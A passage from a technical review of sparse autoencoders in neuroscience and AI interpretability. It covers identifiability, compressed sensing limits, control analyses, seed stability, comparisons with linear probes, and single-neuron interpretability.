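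The ten latents also illustrate the main limit of encoding models. If these voxels have one preference for people, the SAE has divided it among several latents, and no single latent corresponds to what the voxels respond to. A good fit shows that some combination of the model's features helps predict the response, but not that the brain represents those features as separate units, because a differently divided dictionary could predict the voxels equally well.

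In the language areas as a whole, LASSO mostly selected from the first 128 latents, which make up 0.4% of the dictionary. Lepori and colleagues take this to mean that brain responses correspond to the broadest features of the language model. They checked that later latents were active often enough to be available to LASSO. Still, it is hard to estimate the weight of a latent that is active in only three of 200 sentences. The coarseness of voxels could also explain the result, as they acknowledge, because averaging many neurons may hide specific preferences.

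Lepori and colleagues also found that language areas largely share the same latents. Latents selected for a voxel in one area predicted voxels in other areas almost as well as voxels in the same area (average scores of 0.50 and 0.51, respectively). In *Back to the Feature*, Kleinman and Goldstein (2026) reached a different conclusion using electrodes on the surface of the brain. Areas looked alike with dense predictors, but with an SAE and LASSO, a temporal and a frontal area had distinct sets of latents. Electrodes track much faster changes in activity than fMRI does, so both results could be right. But the difference between areas could also come from LASSO, which can select a "doctor" latent for one area and a "hospital" latent for another even when both areas respond identically. Testing whether each area's latents also predict the other area, as Lepori and colleagues did, guards against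 this mistake.

### Matching one latent to each voxel

*Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* assigns each voxel its single best-matching latent instead of fitting a regression. The researchers trained SAEs on every layer of six vision models, with 16 latents per unit, and compared the latents with brain responses from the Natural Scenes Dataset. The highest cosine similarity for any voxel was 0.76, but the average over all voxels and people was 0.24. Fitted encoding models averaged 0.34.

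Chance can't explain an average of 0.24, because with 9,000 pictures the best of a million unrelated latents would reach only about 0.05. But the researchers left out the ReLU when they computed the matches, so each "latent" was an ordinary weighted sum of the vision model's units and was active for every picture. The matches therefore show that some directions in the models' activity resemble voxel responses. They don't test whether a *sparse* code resembles voxel responses better, or show that SAE directions match better than an equal number of random ones.

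The researchers also compared the pattern of similarities among the matched latents with the pattern among the fitted encoding models' weights, which they treated as ground truth. Agreement ranged from 0.19 for one version of CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, to 0.50 for a model trained to fill in missing parts of pictures. That CLIP model had the best average match to voxel responses, so the two measures ranked the models quite differently. Encoding weights are also a questionable ground truth because correlated predictors leave them ambiguous.

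A later version of the work, *SAEs-BrainMap* (Mao, 2026), makes more modest claims. It selects the 100 latents that correlate most with a brain region and uses CLIP to check whether the images that activate them most fit the region's known preference. It concludes that the selectivity of some latents "appears to be consistent" with a preference for faces, bodies, places, words or food. Here brain recordings mainly help researchers find interesting latents in the vision model, and they can do this even if the brain doesn't use the same units.

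### The same features in different mixtures

Both language studies that compared SAE latents with a model's original activity found that the latents predicted brain responses no more accurately. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, argue that SAEs should often raise the measured similarity between two systems, because the systems can hold the same features in different mixtures and so look less alike than they are.

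Their argument is simplest for measures that pair each unit in one system with a unit in the other and average the correlations. If one network has a neuron for each feature, while each neuron in another network mixes $n$ unrelated features equally, the best pairs correlate at only $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.58 for three features. If an SAE recovered the original features from both networks, the correlation would be 1. This effect doesn't require superposition. Two neurons that mix cats and cars along perpendicular directions, as in the earlier example, also correlate at only 0.71 with a cat neuron and a car neuron.

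Longon and colleagues tested the idea on small networks that had to store 64 artificial features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. They trained two copies of each network from different random starting points. Replacing neurons with SAE latents made the copies look much more alike with 16 or 32 neurons but less alike with 8, perhaps because the two 8-neuron copies had stored different features. In pairs of ResNet50 image networks, using latents lowered the similarity in a middle layer and raised it in a late one. In pairs of vision transformers, it raised the similarity in both layers tested.

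Regression is less sensitive to mixing because its weights can undo the mixture of cats and cars. It fails when there are more features than units, as in the embedding with time, space and number. In that case, separating the features in the AI model should help predict brain responses, even if the voxels remain mixed.

Longon and colleagues compared how well the original units of a late network layer and that layer's SAE latents predicted voxel responses in the higher visual areas. They used data from four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset who had each seen 10,000 pictures three times. For one participant, the latents improved the score by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer, and the other three participants showed similar patterns. These are relative gains, so a 13.9% gain would raise a score of 0.50 to about 0.57.

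The SAE also supplied several times as many predictors. Ridge regression and testing on new pictures should prevent the extra predictors from helping through memorisation alone. But latents are nonlinear functions of the original units, and a large set of nonlinear predictors can improve a regression even if none of them corresponds to a feature. Longon and colleagues therefore included SAEs with random weights and the same number of latents as a control. However, the gains of 13.9% and 3.5% are relative to the original units, so they include whatever a random expansion would have added. The gain from separating features is the difference between trained and random SAEs, which may be smaller.

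Another result from the same experiments counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that SAEs recover the same features in two networks. If they did, the latents of one network should predict the latents of the other very well. With regression, the latents predicted each other less well than the original units did in every case except the small networks with 32 neurons. Longon and colleagues suggest that errors in the two SAEs add up. They also acknowledge that an SAE might create new representations instead of separating existing ones.

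The gain may also depend on the type of model, as Guo and colleagues found none with GPT-2 XL. The data could also explain the difference, since each fMRI scan of a story blends several words, while each visual response is to a single picture. Even a large gain would be evidence about superposition only in the AI model, because the regression separates that model's features but not the voxels. Longon and colleagues write that it is uncertain whether brains use superposition at all.

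## When a sparse decomposition finds features that are really there

Accurate predictions and sensible labels can't show that a latent corresponds to a feature the brain represents. Mathematicians instead assume that the features exist and work out what conditions the data must meet for a method to find them. Features are identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine them uniquely, apart from their order and scale. Meeting the conditions doesn't prove that a result is right, because the assumptions may be false. But if a recording clearly doesn't meet the conditions, there is little reason to trust the latents found in it.

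### How many neurons are enough

Compressed sensing is the theory of recovering a long list of numbers from a much shorter list of measurements when most of the numbers are zero. Here the long list holds the strengths of $N$ features, at most $K$ of them active at once, and the measurements are the activities of $M$ neurons. Klindt and colleagues give the standard result. If the feature directions are known and suitably spread out, recovery succeeds with high probability when

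$$M > C\,K\ln\frac{N}{K}.$$

The constant $C$ depends on the directions. It is about 2 for random directions and noiseless measurements.

*Complete or Sparse* uses recordings with realistic neuron counts, 58 from the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of one macaque and 110 from another. Suppose there are 1,000 possible features and each picture contains 10 of them. Then $K\ln(N/K)$ is 46, so about 92 neurons are enough, and only the larger recording has that many. With 20 features per picture, the requirement rises to about 156 neurons, more than either recording has. With 10,000 possible features and still 10 per picture, it would be only about 138. The number of features active at once therefore matters much more than the total number of possible features, and nobody knows how many are active at once for natural pictures. Noise raises the requirement further.

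Recovering the features also requires their directions to be different enough from each other. One simple guarantee requires every pair to have a cosine similarity below $1/(2K-1)$, which is 0.053 for 10 active features. Among 110 neurons, even random directions typically overlap by about 0.1, so they don't meet this condition. Recovery can still work for most combinations of features, which is the case the formula above describes. But directions in the brain are probably less spread out than random ones, since neurons that respond to dogs tend to respond to cats too.

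In the earlier example with two neurons and three features, the response (0.71, 0.71) could come from feature three alone or from features one and two together. Suppose an unrecorded third neuron responds to feature three at 0.5 and does not respond to the other two. Feature three alone would produce (0.71, 0.71, 0.5), and features one and two together (0.71, 0.71, 0). Recording that neuron would have distinguished the two explanations without any sparsity penalty.

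A third neuron would not always distinguish the two readings. If it responded to features one and two at 0.5 each and to feature three at 0.71, both readings would produce a response of 0.71 in it. The added neurons need to have different tuning, so a hundred neurons with similar preferences can be less useful than ten with varied ones.

### Learning the directions as well as the strengths

Compressed sensing assumes that the directions are known, which Klindt and colleagues call unrealistic for neural data, so researchers have to learn the directions from the same recording. In simulations in *Complete or Sparse*, a method trained on the true feature strengths recovered them almost perfectly. A method that learned the dictionary without them reached a correlation of about 0.86 when one feature was active at a time, and did worse as more became active together.

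A recording with enough neurons for compressed sensing may still have too little data to learn the dictionary. In the IT example, a dictionary of 1,000 directions among 110 neurons has 110,000 entries. Recording responses to 3,200 pictures gives 352,000 noisy measurements, or about three per entry. If each picture contains 10 features, the average feature appears in only 32 pictures, each time mixed with nine others.

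With enough data, however, a method can sometimes learn the features' directions even when it would struggle to recover their strengths at any one moment. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activity in 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at once. Here $K\ln(N/K)$ is already 101 before multiplying by the constant. A TopK autoencoder still found 99.9% of the directions when all features were equally common. This is possible because the method can use every sample in which a feature appears to learn its direction, but has only one sample from which to recover its strength at a given moment. Three other types of SAE found almost none of the directions.

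The results were worse in the more realistic case where some features were much rarer than others. TopK found 43% of the directions and the other three SAEs found 7% to 9%, almost all of them for the most common features. All four still explained about 71% of the variance, so the reconstruction error did not show what they had missed.

More data can't separate features that always occur together. As *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, no method based on reconstruction can do this reliably without further assumptions. If a mouse's pupils widen every time it runs, an SAE can't reliably separate running from arousal. Neuroscientists can often design an experiment that separates the two, for example by startling a mouse that is standing still.

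### When single neurons should represent single features

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, combine these ideas in three steps. They first use identifiability theory to argue that a network trained to classify its inputs represents the underlying features linearly, with each neuron carrying a weighted sum of them. They then use sparse coding to separate the features, which works under the conditions given by compressed sensing. Finally, they judge the result with measures of interpretability, because the true features of real data are unknown.

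In a preprint, Klindt and colleagues illustrate the first step with an image network. Its response to a picture of an elephant and a pink ball is close to the sum of its responses to each alone. In IT, neuroscientists have often found that the response to two objects is closer to the average of the separate responses than to their sum. Averaging would halve the strengths that a dictionary recovers but leave the directions unchanged, so it is a fairly mild violation of additivity.

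A more serious problem is that the theorem behind the first step requires a network that has reached the best possible solution to a classification task. The network must also have as many neurons as features, which rules out superposition. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The last step also assumes that true features are easier to interpret than mixtures of them, which may be false for a brain area whose variables have no everyday names.

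*Complete or Sparse*, from October 2026, partly fills the gap by distinguishing the number of features from the number of independent combinations of them that matter for the task. Suppose there are 1,000 features, but the correct answer depends on them only through 100 weighted sums. A network with at least 100 neurons can represent those sums linearly. If the features are also sparse enough, and the weighted sums different enough, sparse coding can recover all 1,000 features from the distributed code. With fewer than 100 neurons, the best code is generally nonlinear, and even a perfect linear dictionary would describe it badly. The paper confirmed this in simulations with eight weighted sums, where nonlinear encoders did better than linear ones with fewer than eight neurons, and both did almost perfectly with eight or more.

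For each neuron to represent one feature, the theory requires that activity can't be negative, that it uses energy, as it does in real neurons, and that the numbers of neurons, features and relevant combinations are all equal. A brain area is unlikely to have exactly as many neurons as features, and the theorem doesn't cover areas with more neurons than features. It offers one explanation for highly selective neurons, but it can't predict where in the brain they occur.

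The macaque recordings provide only a weak test. If single neurons recover true features, the most interpretable neurons in one animal should have the closest counterparts in another. The correlation between interpretability and closeness of match was positive in all 12 comparisons between image networks. It was also positive between the two monkeys, at 0.158 and 0.135 depending on the direction, but neither was statistically significant (p = 0.10 and 0.31).

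### What the objective makes a dictionary look like

These theories assume that the data has true features and address whether a method can find them. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026), by contrast, makes no assumption about how the data arose. It derives properties that any dictionary must have when no small change can lower the sum of the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty. Such a dictionary can't contain a latent that is active only when another one is active, unless the two have the same direction.

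Suppose all dogs produce activity along (1, 0), and labradors add activity along (0, 1). A labrador then produces (1, 1). With one latent for dogs and another for labradors, the penalty is 2. A single labrador latent pointing along (0.71, 0.71) reproduces the same response with a penalty of 1.41. The dictionary therefore ends up with one latent for labradors and one for all other dogs, even though the data contain a general signal for "dog". AI researchers call this feature absorption. Feature splitting, in which a broad latent from a small dictionary breaks up into narrower ones in a larger dictionary, has the same cause.

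An SAE trained on a macaque face area might likewise return one latent for familiar faces and another for unfamiliar ones. The area could still have a general signal for faces.

Dorrell's theory also covers variables that are rarely zero. With a very small penalty, a variable that stays at its minimum more than half the time gets one latent, and any other variable gets two latents with opposite directions. Arousal changes continuously, so it should be split into a "high arousal" latent and a "low arousal" latent.

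If the dictionary can grow without limit, splitting continues until every sample has its own latent, except where samples lie along the same ray. This happens because, when a sample activates two latents, a new latent pointing straight at that sample reproduces it with a smaller penalty. In a noisy brain recording, hardly any two samples lie exactly along the same ray, so this exception would rarely stop the splitting.

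Dorrell tested an SAE for GPT-2 and found no violations of the rule among 3,700 latents on the kind of text it was trained on. Violations appeared when he applied the same SAE to French, German or computer code. This suggests a quick test for neuroscientists who want to reuse a dictionary from one session or task in another. Passing would show only that the dictionary still fits the objective, not that its latents are features. The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, and he derived them for ideal dictionary learning, without accounting for the limits of a particular encoder.

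Real SAEs may not reach such a solution. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data in which some features occurred only with others. None recovered the full dictionary, and none merged the nested features as theory predicts for the best solution. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but most of their directions were far from the true ones, with typical cosine similarities of 0.5 to 0.7, and they activated about ten times too many latents. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains how this can happen. Unless the sparsity constraint is strong enough, infinitely many dictionaries achieve a low reconstruction error without containing the true features.

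### Encoders that take one step

Even with a correct dictionary, an ordinary SAE encoder can get the feature strengths wrong, because it can't always match a full search on each sample. O'Neill and colleagues call this difference the amortisation gap, since the encoder is trained once and reused on all later samples instead of solving each one separately. With $M$ neurons, the encoder's values before the ReLU lie in a flat space of at most $M$ dimensions. When there are more features than neurons, applying the same simple nonlinearity to each latent can't always turn these values into the right pattern of zeros.

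O'Neill and colleagues measured the effect on artificial data with 16 features, 8 neurons and 3 active features. When they supplied the true dictionary, the strengths from an encoder with an extra layer correlated nearly 10% better with the true strengths than the SAE's did, and refining the strengths separately for each sample worked best. When the methods had to learn everything from 1,024 training samples, classical sparse coding beat the SAE by more than 10% on the strengths and by about 10% on the dictionary. The gap was larger with 1,000 features, 200 neurons and 20 active features, which is closer to a real recording.

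Two newer papers also find that recovery can fail for reasons other than a wrong dictionary. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* shows that the latents can be wrong even if the SAE has the right dictionary and reconstructs the data exactly. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that standard SAEs generally shrink some features and lose others unless the true features are extremely sparse.

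This problem is avoidable for brain recordings. AI researchers use a one-step encoder because they have billions of samples. An hour of spikes in 50-millisecond bins gives only 72,000 samples, and an ordinary computer can run a full search for each. DUNL, the method for dopamine and thalamic neurons, already uses many steps. But a better search doesn't always give latents that are easier to name. On GPT-2, O'Neill and colleagues found that sparse coding and the SAE had similar interpretability scores, with medians around 0.6, while the encoder with an extra layer reached 0.83, though they had not fully optimised their sparse coding method for data of this size.

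### Variables that form curves

All these results assume that each feature has one direction, but many variables in the brain don't fit this description. The direction an animal's head faces returns to its starting point after a full turn, so the corresponding activity forms a closed loop. An animal's position in a room corresponds to a curved sheet. Mathematicians call such shapes manifolds. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves that giving each latent a single direction causes splitting when a feature has two or more dimensions.

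*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a concept manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of latents describes the whole manifold. In shattering, each latent covers its own patch. In dilution, which falls between the two, many latents overlap and no compact group covers the whole manifold.

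In the pedalling example from the motor cortex, activity traces a circle in two dimensions, and the result depends on how many latents can be active at once. If two can be active, four latents pointing up, down, left and right reproduce the circle exactly. If only one can be active, the earlier example's twelve latents explain about 98% of the variance, and 24 explain more than 99%. Each increase in dictionary size improves the fit, so reconstruction error can never be used to tell that there is just one circular variable.

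Bhalla and colleagues tested this on artificial mixtures of 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, with four shapes per sample. Capture was best when the SAE also had about four active latents. They then trained five types of SAE on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, and none achieved compact capture. With calendar years, for example, some latents responded to a particular decade and others to the last digit, becoming active every ten years. They compared these responses to tuning curves, the graphs neuroscientists use to show how a neuron's firing depends on a variable such as orientation.

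The width of an SAE latent's tuning curve depends partly on the size of the dictionary. This could mislead neuroscientists studying V1, where individual neurons respond to narrow ranges of orientation, so orientation-tuned latents may look biologically realistic. Researchers could train dictionaries of several sizes and see whether the curves keep getting narrower as the dictionary grows. If they do, the latents are pieces of a continuous variable, and their number doesn't measure how many features the brain represents.

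Researchers can sometimes reassemble the pieces. Bhalla and colleagues did this with an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of latents tends to be active together or to exclude each other, after accounting for all the others. The patches of a shattered loop exclude each other strongly, so they form a recognisable group even though their directions differ. The method recovered the known shapes in the artificial data and the groups for temperature and colour in Llama. It is less reliable when latents respond to a mixture of variables, and Bhalla and colleagues call it a workaround.

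### Dependence across time and between neurons

Lubana, Rager and colleagues showed in *Priors in Time* (2025) that SAEs implicitly assume that each moment is independent of earlier ones and that roughly the same number of features is needed throughout. Language model activity violates both assumptions, since it depends on earlier activity and becomes more complex as a text goes on. They propose first separating out the part of the activity that past activity predicts, then applying sparsity to the rest.

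Brain recordings probably violate these assumptions more severely. Movements, moods and calcium signals often last longer than a single time bin. If activity typically stays correlated for about a second, the 72,000 bins in an hour contain about as much information as 1,800 independent samples. Testing an SAE on randomly chosen bins is also too easy, because almost every test bin has near-identical neighbours in the training data. Researchers should hold out whole blocks of time instead.

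Neurons also share fluctuations unrelated to the stimulus. If 100 neurons have noise of equal variance, with a correlation of only 0.1 between each pair, the variance along the direction in which all neurons rise and fall together is 10.9 times that of a single neuron, compared with 0.9 times in every other direction. Averaging over neurons doesn't remove this shared noise. An SAE will probably devote latents to it because that greatly improves the reconstruction.

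Such a latent may be real in that it reflects arousal or attention, or it may reflect head movement in a scanner or an eye blink in an EEG. Either way, it isn't a feature of the pictures. Showing the same picture many times helps to distinguish these latents from ones that represent something in the picture, which should respond similarly each time.

### Untrained networks and random directions

No recording meets all the conditions, so researchers also need controls that show what the same method returns when there is nothing to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then scored how easy a sample of latents from each SAE was to describe. The scores were often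 similar for trained and random models, especially large ones.

The random models still received ordinary text, which has a sparse structure of its own. A latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing. When Heap and colleagues replaced each word's representation with fresh noise every time the word appeared, the scores for how easily latents could be described fell almost to chance. One other measure did capture the most important difference between the trained and random models, which these scores missed. In deeper layers of trained models, latents responded to a wider variety of words, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few.

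Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained model and restricted the SAE. In some versions the directions or the encoder weights stayed at their random starting values, and in another the directions could move only slightly. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts with a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits. The version with slight movement is a weaker control than it sounds, because a direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a true feature, while random directions in a layer of this size typically overlap by about 0.02.

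Neuroscientists can't record an untrained adult brain, but they can run an untrained copy of any network trained on brain data, such as POYO+ or the EEG models. For direct recordings, they could run the same pictures through an untrained image network, pick as many of its units as there were recorded neurons, and add realistic noise. If an SAE finds equally convincing latents in those units, the pictures probably explain the latents. Random directions, which Duan and Qiu used as a control for heart recordings, are even easier to test.

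### Shuffled data

A shuffle destroys one kind of structure and keeps the rest, so the choice of shuffle determines what a comparison can show.

| Control data | What stays the same | What a latent may reflect if it appears only in the real data |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle each neuron's time bins separately | Each neuron's range of activity | Any relation between neurons |
| Generate random activity with the same correlations | How strongly each pair of neurons is correlated | Structure beyond pairwise correlations, such as sparse features |
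| Swap each neuron's responses between repeats of the same stimulus | Each neuron's average response to each stimulus | Fluctuations shared between neurons |
| Shift the behavioural record in time | All neural activity and all behaviour | A link between the two (here the latent's match to behaviour is what disappears) |

The first shuffle is the easiest to beat and the least informative, because almost any recording contains some relation between neurons. Unlike the other shuffles, the third should preserve a latent that represents something in the stimulus and eliminate one that reflects shared fluctuations.

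*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a shuffled control to test whether SAE features last over time. In both language models tested, after a latent became active, the signal along its direction faded more slowly in natural documents than in the control. This shows that the activity has structure in time that an ordinary SAE does not model. In a brain recording, the same result would be harder to interpret, because a slow calcium sensor or a drifting electrode also makes signals last.

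### Agreement between training runs

If the data determine the features, SAEs that start from different random weights (seeds) should find the same ones. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats disagreement between runs as a failure of identifiability that can undermine the use of SAEs in science.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing if another SAE had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, latents reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The rates clustered at the extremes, with many latents appearing in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable latents were active less often and mattered less for reconstruction, even after the researchers adjusted for this. But they weren't pure noise, because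 together they occupied similar subspaces in each run. As with the heart recordings, the SAEs divided much the same region of activity space in different ways, as one would expect if each run cut a loop into patches at different points.

The threshold of 0.7 is strict for GPT-2, whose layer has 768 units, but much too lenient for a small recording. With 10 neurons and 100 latents, a random direction has a 56% chance of matching a latent above 0.7. Neuroscientists therefore need to calculate the chance level for their own number of neurons and latents.

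Agreement between seeds can also reflect a bias that all the runs share. In the two-neuron example, every run with an L1 penalty would learn feature three, even if features one and two were the true cause. New seeds don't help with noise either, since every run uses the same noisy recording. Training on separate halves of the recording is a better test, and finding matching latents in another animal is an even stronger one.

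### Limiting false discoveries

Testing many latents against the same variable is bound to produce some chance matches. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with a statistical method called knockoffs. The method creates an artificial partner for each latent, with the same correlations to the other latents but no link of its own to the variable of interest. A classifier then receives the latents and their partners together. If a latent represents the variable, it should get a larger weight than its partner. If it doesn't, the two are equally likely to get the larger weight, so the number of partners whose weights exceed their latents' by a given margin shows how many false discoveries to expect at that margin.

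Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active of 32,768 latents in a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries on average, the method selected 129 latents as related to whether a review was positive or negative. He concludes that the other 75% carry noise or spurious correlations, but this doesn't follow. A latent can miss the threshold because it represents something unrelated to sentiment, because another latent carries the same information, or because the test was too weak.

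The guarantee depends on imitating the latents accurately. Enkhbayar assumed they were Gaussian, which poorly describes a latent that is zero most of the time. In brain recordings, neighbouring time bins also aren't independent, so each row of data should be a whole trial rather than a bin. Most experiments have at most a few thousand trials, often fewer than the number of latents. Researchers would first have to narrow down the latents, either by how active they are, as Enkhbayar did, or by using a separate part of the recording.

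## Whether results in brains count as evidence for the methods in AI

AI researchers can't check an SAE against the true features of a language model, because nobody knows what those features are. Neuroscientists know a good deal about what some brain areas represent, so recovering those representations with an SAE might provide evidence that the method works. How much evidence it adds depends partly on how SAEs have performed against strong alternatives in AI.

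### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools in AI

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether SAEs help to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. The standard tool is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activity of a layer's units, with weights learned from labelled examples. It can rely on patterns that hold in its training data but not elsewhere. If SAE latents are the concepts the model really uses, a probe restricted to a few of them should have fewer such patterns available, and so should work better on unfamiliar data.

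The team trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some containing jailbreaks (text meant to make a model ignore its safety training), and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 latents could, and it also handled similar prompts, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

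Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect SAE might fail this test. If a model has separate latents for weapons, poisons and fraud, and the probes are trained only on examples of the first two, a sparse probe would miss requests about fraud even though every latent is correct. An ordinary probe could pick up weaker signs that all harmful requests share. This is a good objection to the results with one or 20 latents. But Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's whole reconstruction, and these too did worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes on the original activity, apparently because the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

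Another problem, raised by a commenter on the post, is that the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the one behind the labels. An SAE could then capture the model's concept accurately and still score worse. A fairer test would be to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes in four conditions where they expected them to help, namely few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAE probes won on some datasets, but adding them to the usual simpler methods did not consistently improve results. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team says it was "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" that disappeared after a hard search for a strong baseline. Neuroscience studies probably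 face the same risk, especially those that compare SAE latents only with single neurons.

SAEs have done better at finding things researchers weren't looking for. Smith and colleagues used them to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts were formatted differently (for example, in whether they ended in brackets), so a probe could have separated the prompts by formatting instead of harmfulness. They also mention signs of success in auditing models and in removing concepts from image generators. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found flaws in datasets about as well with simpler methods.

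Marks describes how an SAE helped to fix a known problem in a classifier, which had come to rely on gender when guessing people's professions from their biographies. Researchers removed the latents that seemed to be about gender, without needing any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later proved a good alternative, which Marks accepts makes the result less impressive. Marks is content to treat SAEs as "fancy clustering" loosely linked to the model's mechanisms. That fits the visual cortex study, in which K-means, a clustering method, scored higher than an SAE.

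These results have changed what the large laboratories work on. Google DeepMind's team made SAE research a lower priority in March 2025, and in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) it gave up ambitious reverse-engineering as its main aim. Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from trying to decompose whole networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) attributes this mainly to urgent safety work, such as investigating misbehaviour, so the decision isn't a judgement of SAEs.

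The probing results matter less for neuroscience than they first appear to. A researcher who wants to decode running speed from a recording should use a linear decoder, as in AI, but most of the brain studies are looking for variables that nobody has thought to label. Finding such variables is still the best-supported use of SAEs in AI.

### The return to single neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs because they believed neurons were too tangled to study, so the findings about single neurons are a bigger challenge. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons are enough to control subject-verb agreement in a language model. In questions that require going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small groups of neurons carried each step, and changing their activity changed the answer.

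Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because those comparisons measured a layer's output, after the network has mixed its neurons' activity together. Arora and colleagues measured the neurons before this mixing, which is like recording spikes instead of EEG. The difference suggests that an SAE's advantage may sometimes come from undoing a mixture that a better choice of measurement would have avoided.

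Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of a language model they tested, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe what each neuron does. Another model, given only a neuron's description, was 95% accurate at telling passages that activate the neuron from random text.

How far this holds across models is less certain. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group writing as inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 models needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per word fragment rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A researcher who understood each of those neurons might still be unable to follow what they do together.

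Neurons also do fairly well in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the model's output. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers, and steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. *Part 1* gives an example of why such neurons can seem to respond to unrelated things. One neuron activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John".

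SAEs may still be necessary elsewhere in a language model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, the channel that carries information from layer to layer, but not in the neurons that read from it and write to it. The channel must carry many signals in limited space, and Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons as well would cause too much interference. If that is right, SAEs are least necessary for the MLP neurons, which are the part of a language model most like a population of spiking neurons. The residual stream might be more like a bundle of nerve fibres that connects two brain areas and has far fewer fibres than either area has neurons.

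How interpretable neurons look also depends on how engineers build the network. When Cammarata first studied InceptionV1, an early image model, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. In a version with the same size and training data but later improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% of them were. If a few design changes can make that much difference between two image models, a finding about either one is a poor guide to the visual cortex, and findings about the visual cortex should also be a poor guide to image models.

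### Checking a method where the answer is known

The best argument for testing SAEs on brains is that decades of experiments have established what the cells in some areas respond to, such as the tilt of edges in V1. If an SAE given only the neurons' activity recovers the same variables, independent evidence supports its result. AI researchers usually lack such evidence for the latents in a language model and have only labels that sound plausible.

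Researchers control what a language model reads, just as they control the stimuli in a brain experiment, so in both cases they can check whether a latent follows a known property of the input, such as the language of a text. They can't check the latents that match no property they know. Suppose a brain area represents 100 features, and neuroscientists know ten of them because those ten are strong and common. An SAE that found only those ten would get a perfect score on the known features and miss the other 90. This is plausible because in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, SAEs that missed most of the features still found the most common ones.

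The test is harder to pass by luck if the people running the analysis don't know the answer. One laboratory could change something in the stimuli without telling the laboratory that fits the dictionary, then ask what changed. DUNL came close to this when it located whisker movements without receiving their times. That success is mainly evidence for DUNL, though, because DUNL assumes brief events with a repeated shape and computes each code in many steps, and the SAEs that AI researchers use do neither.

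The known answers may themselves be unreliable. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a system that people understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip used in early home computers. A simulator gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors as the chip started up three video games, and they treated each switch from off to on as a spike. Some transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, with curves similar to those in papers about V1. Yet Jonas and Kording knew that the transistors they had plotted were not directly involved in setting the brightness, and suspected that the tuning reflected differences between stages of the game. Some of the established tuning in brains could be misleading in the same way.

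They also used non-negative matrix factorisation, one of the older methods that *BrainExplore* compared with an SAE, to reduce the chip's activity to six components, which they compared with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two components followed the clock that keeps the chip in step, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. By the standard of most brain studies this is a success, and in one sense it is, because the clock and the read-write signal exist. But the components do not show how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction, which is what a student of electronics would mean by understanding the chip.

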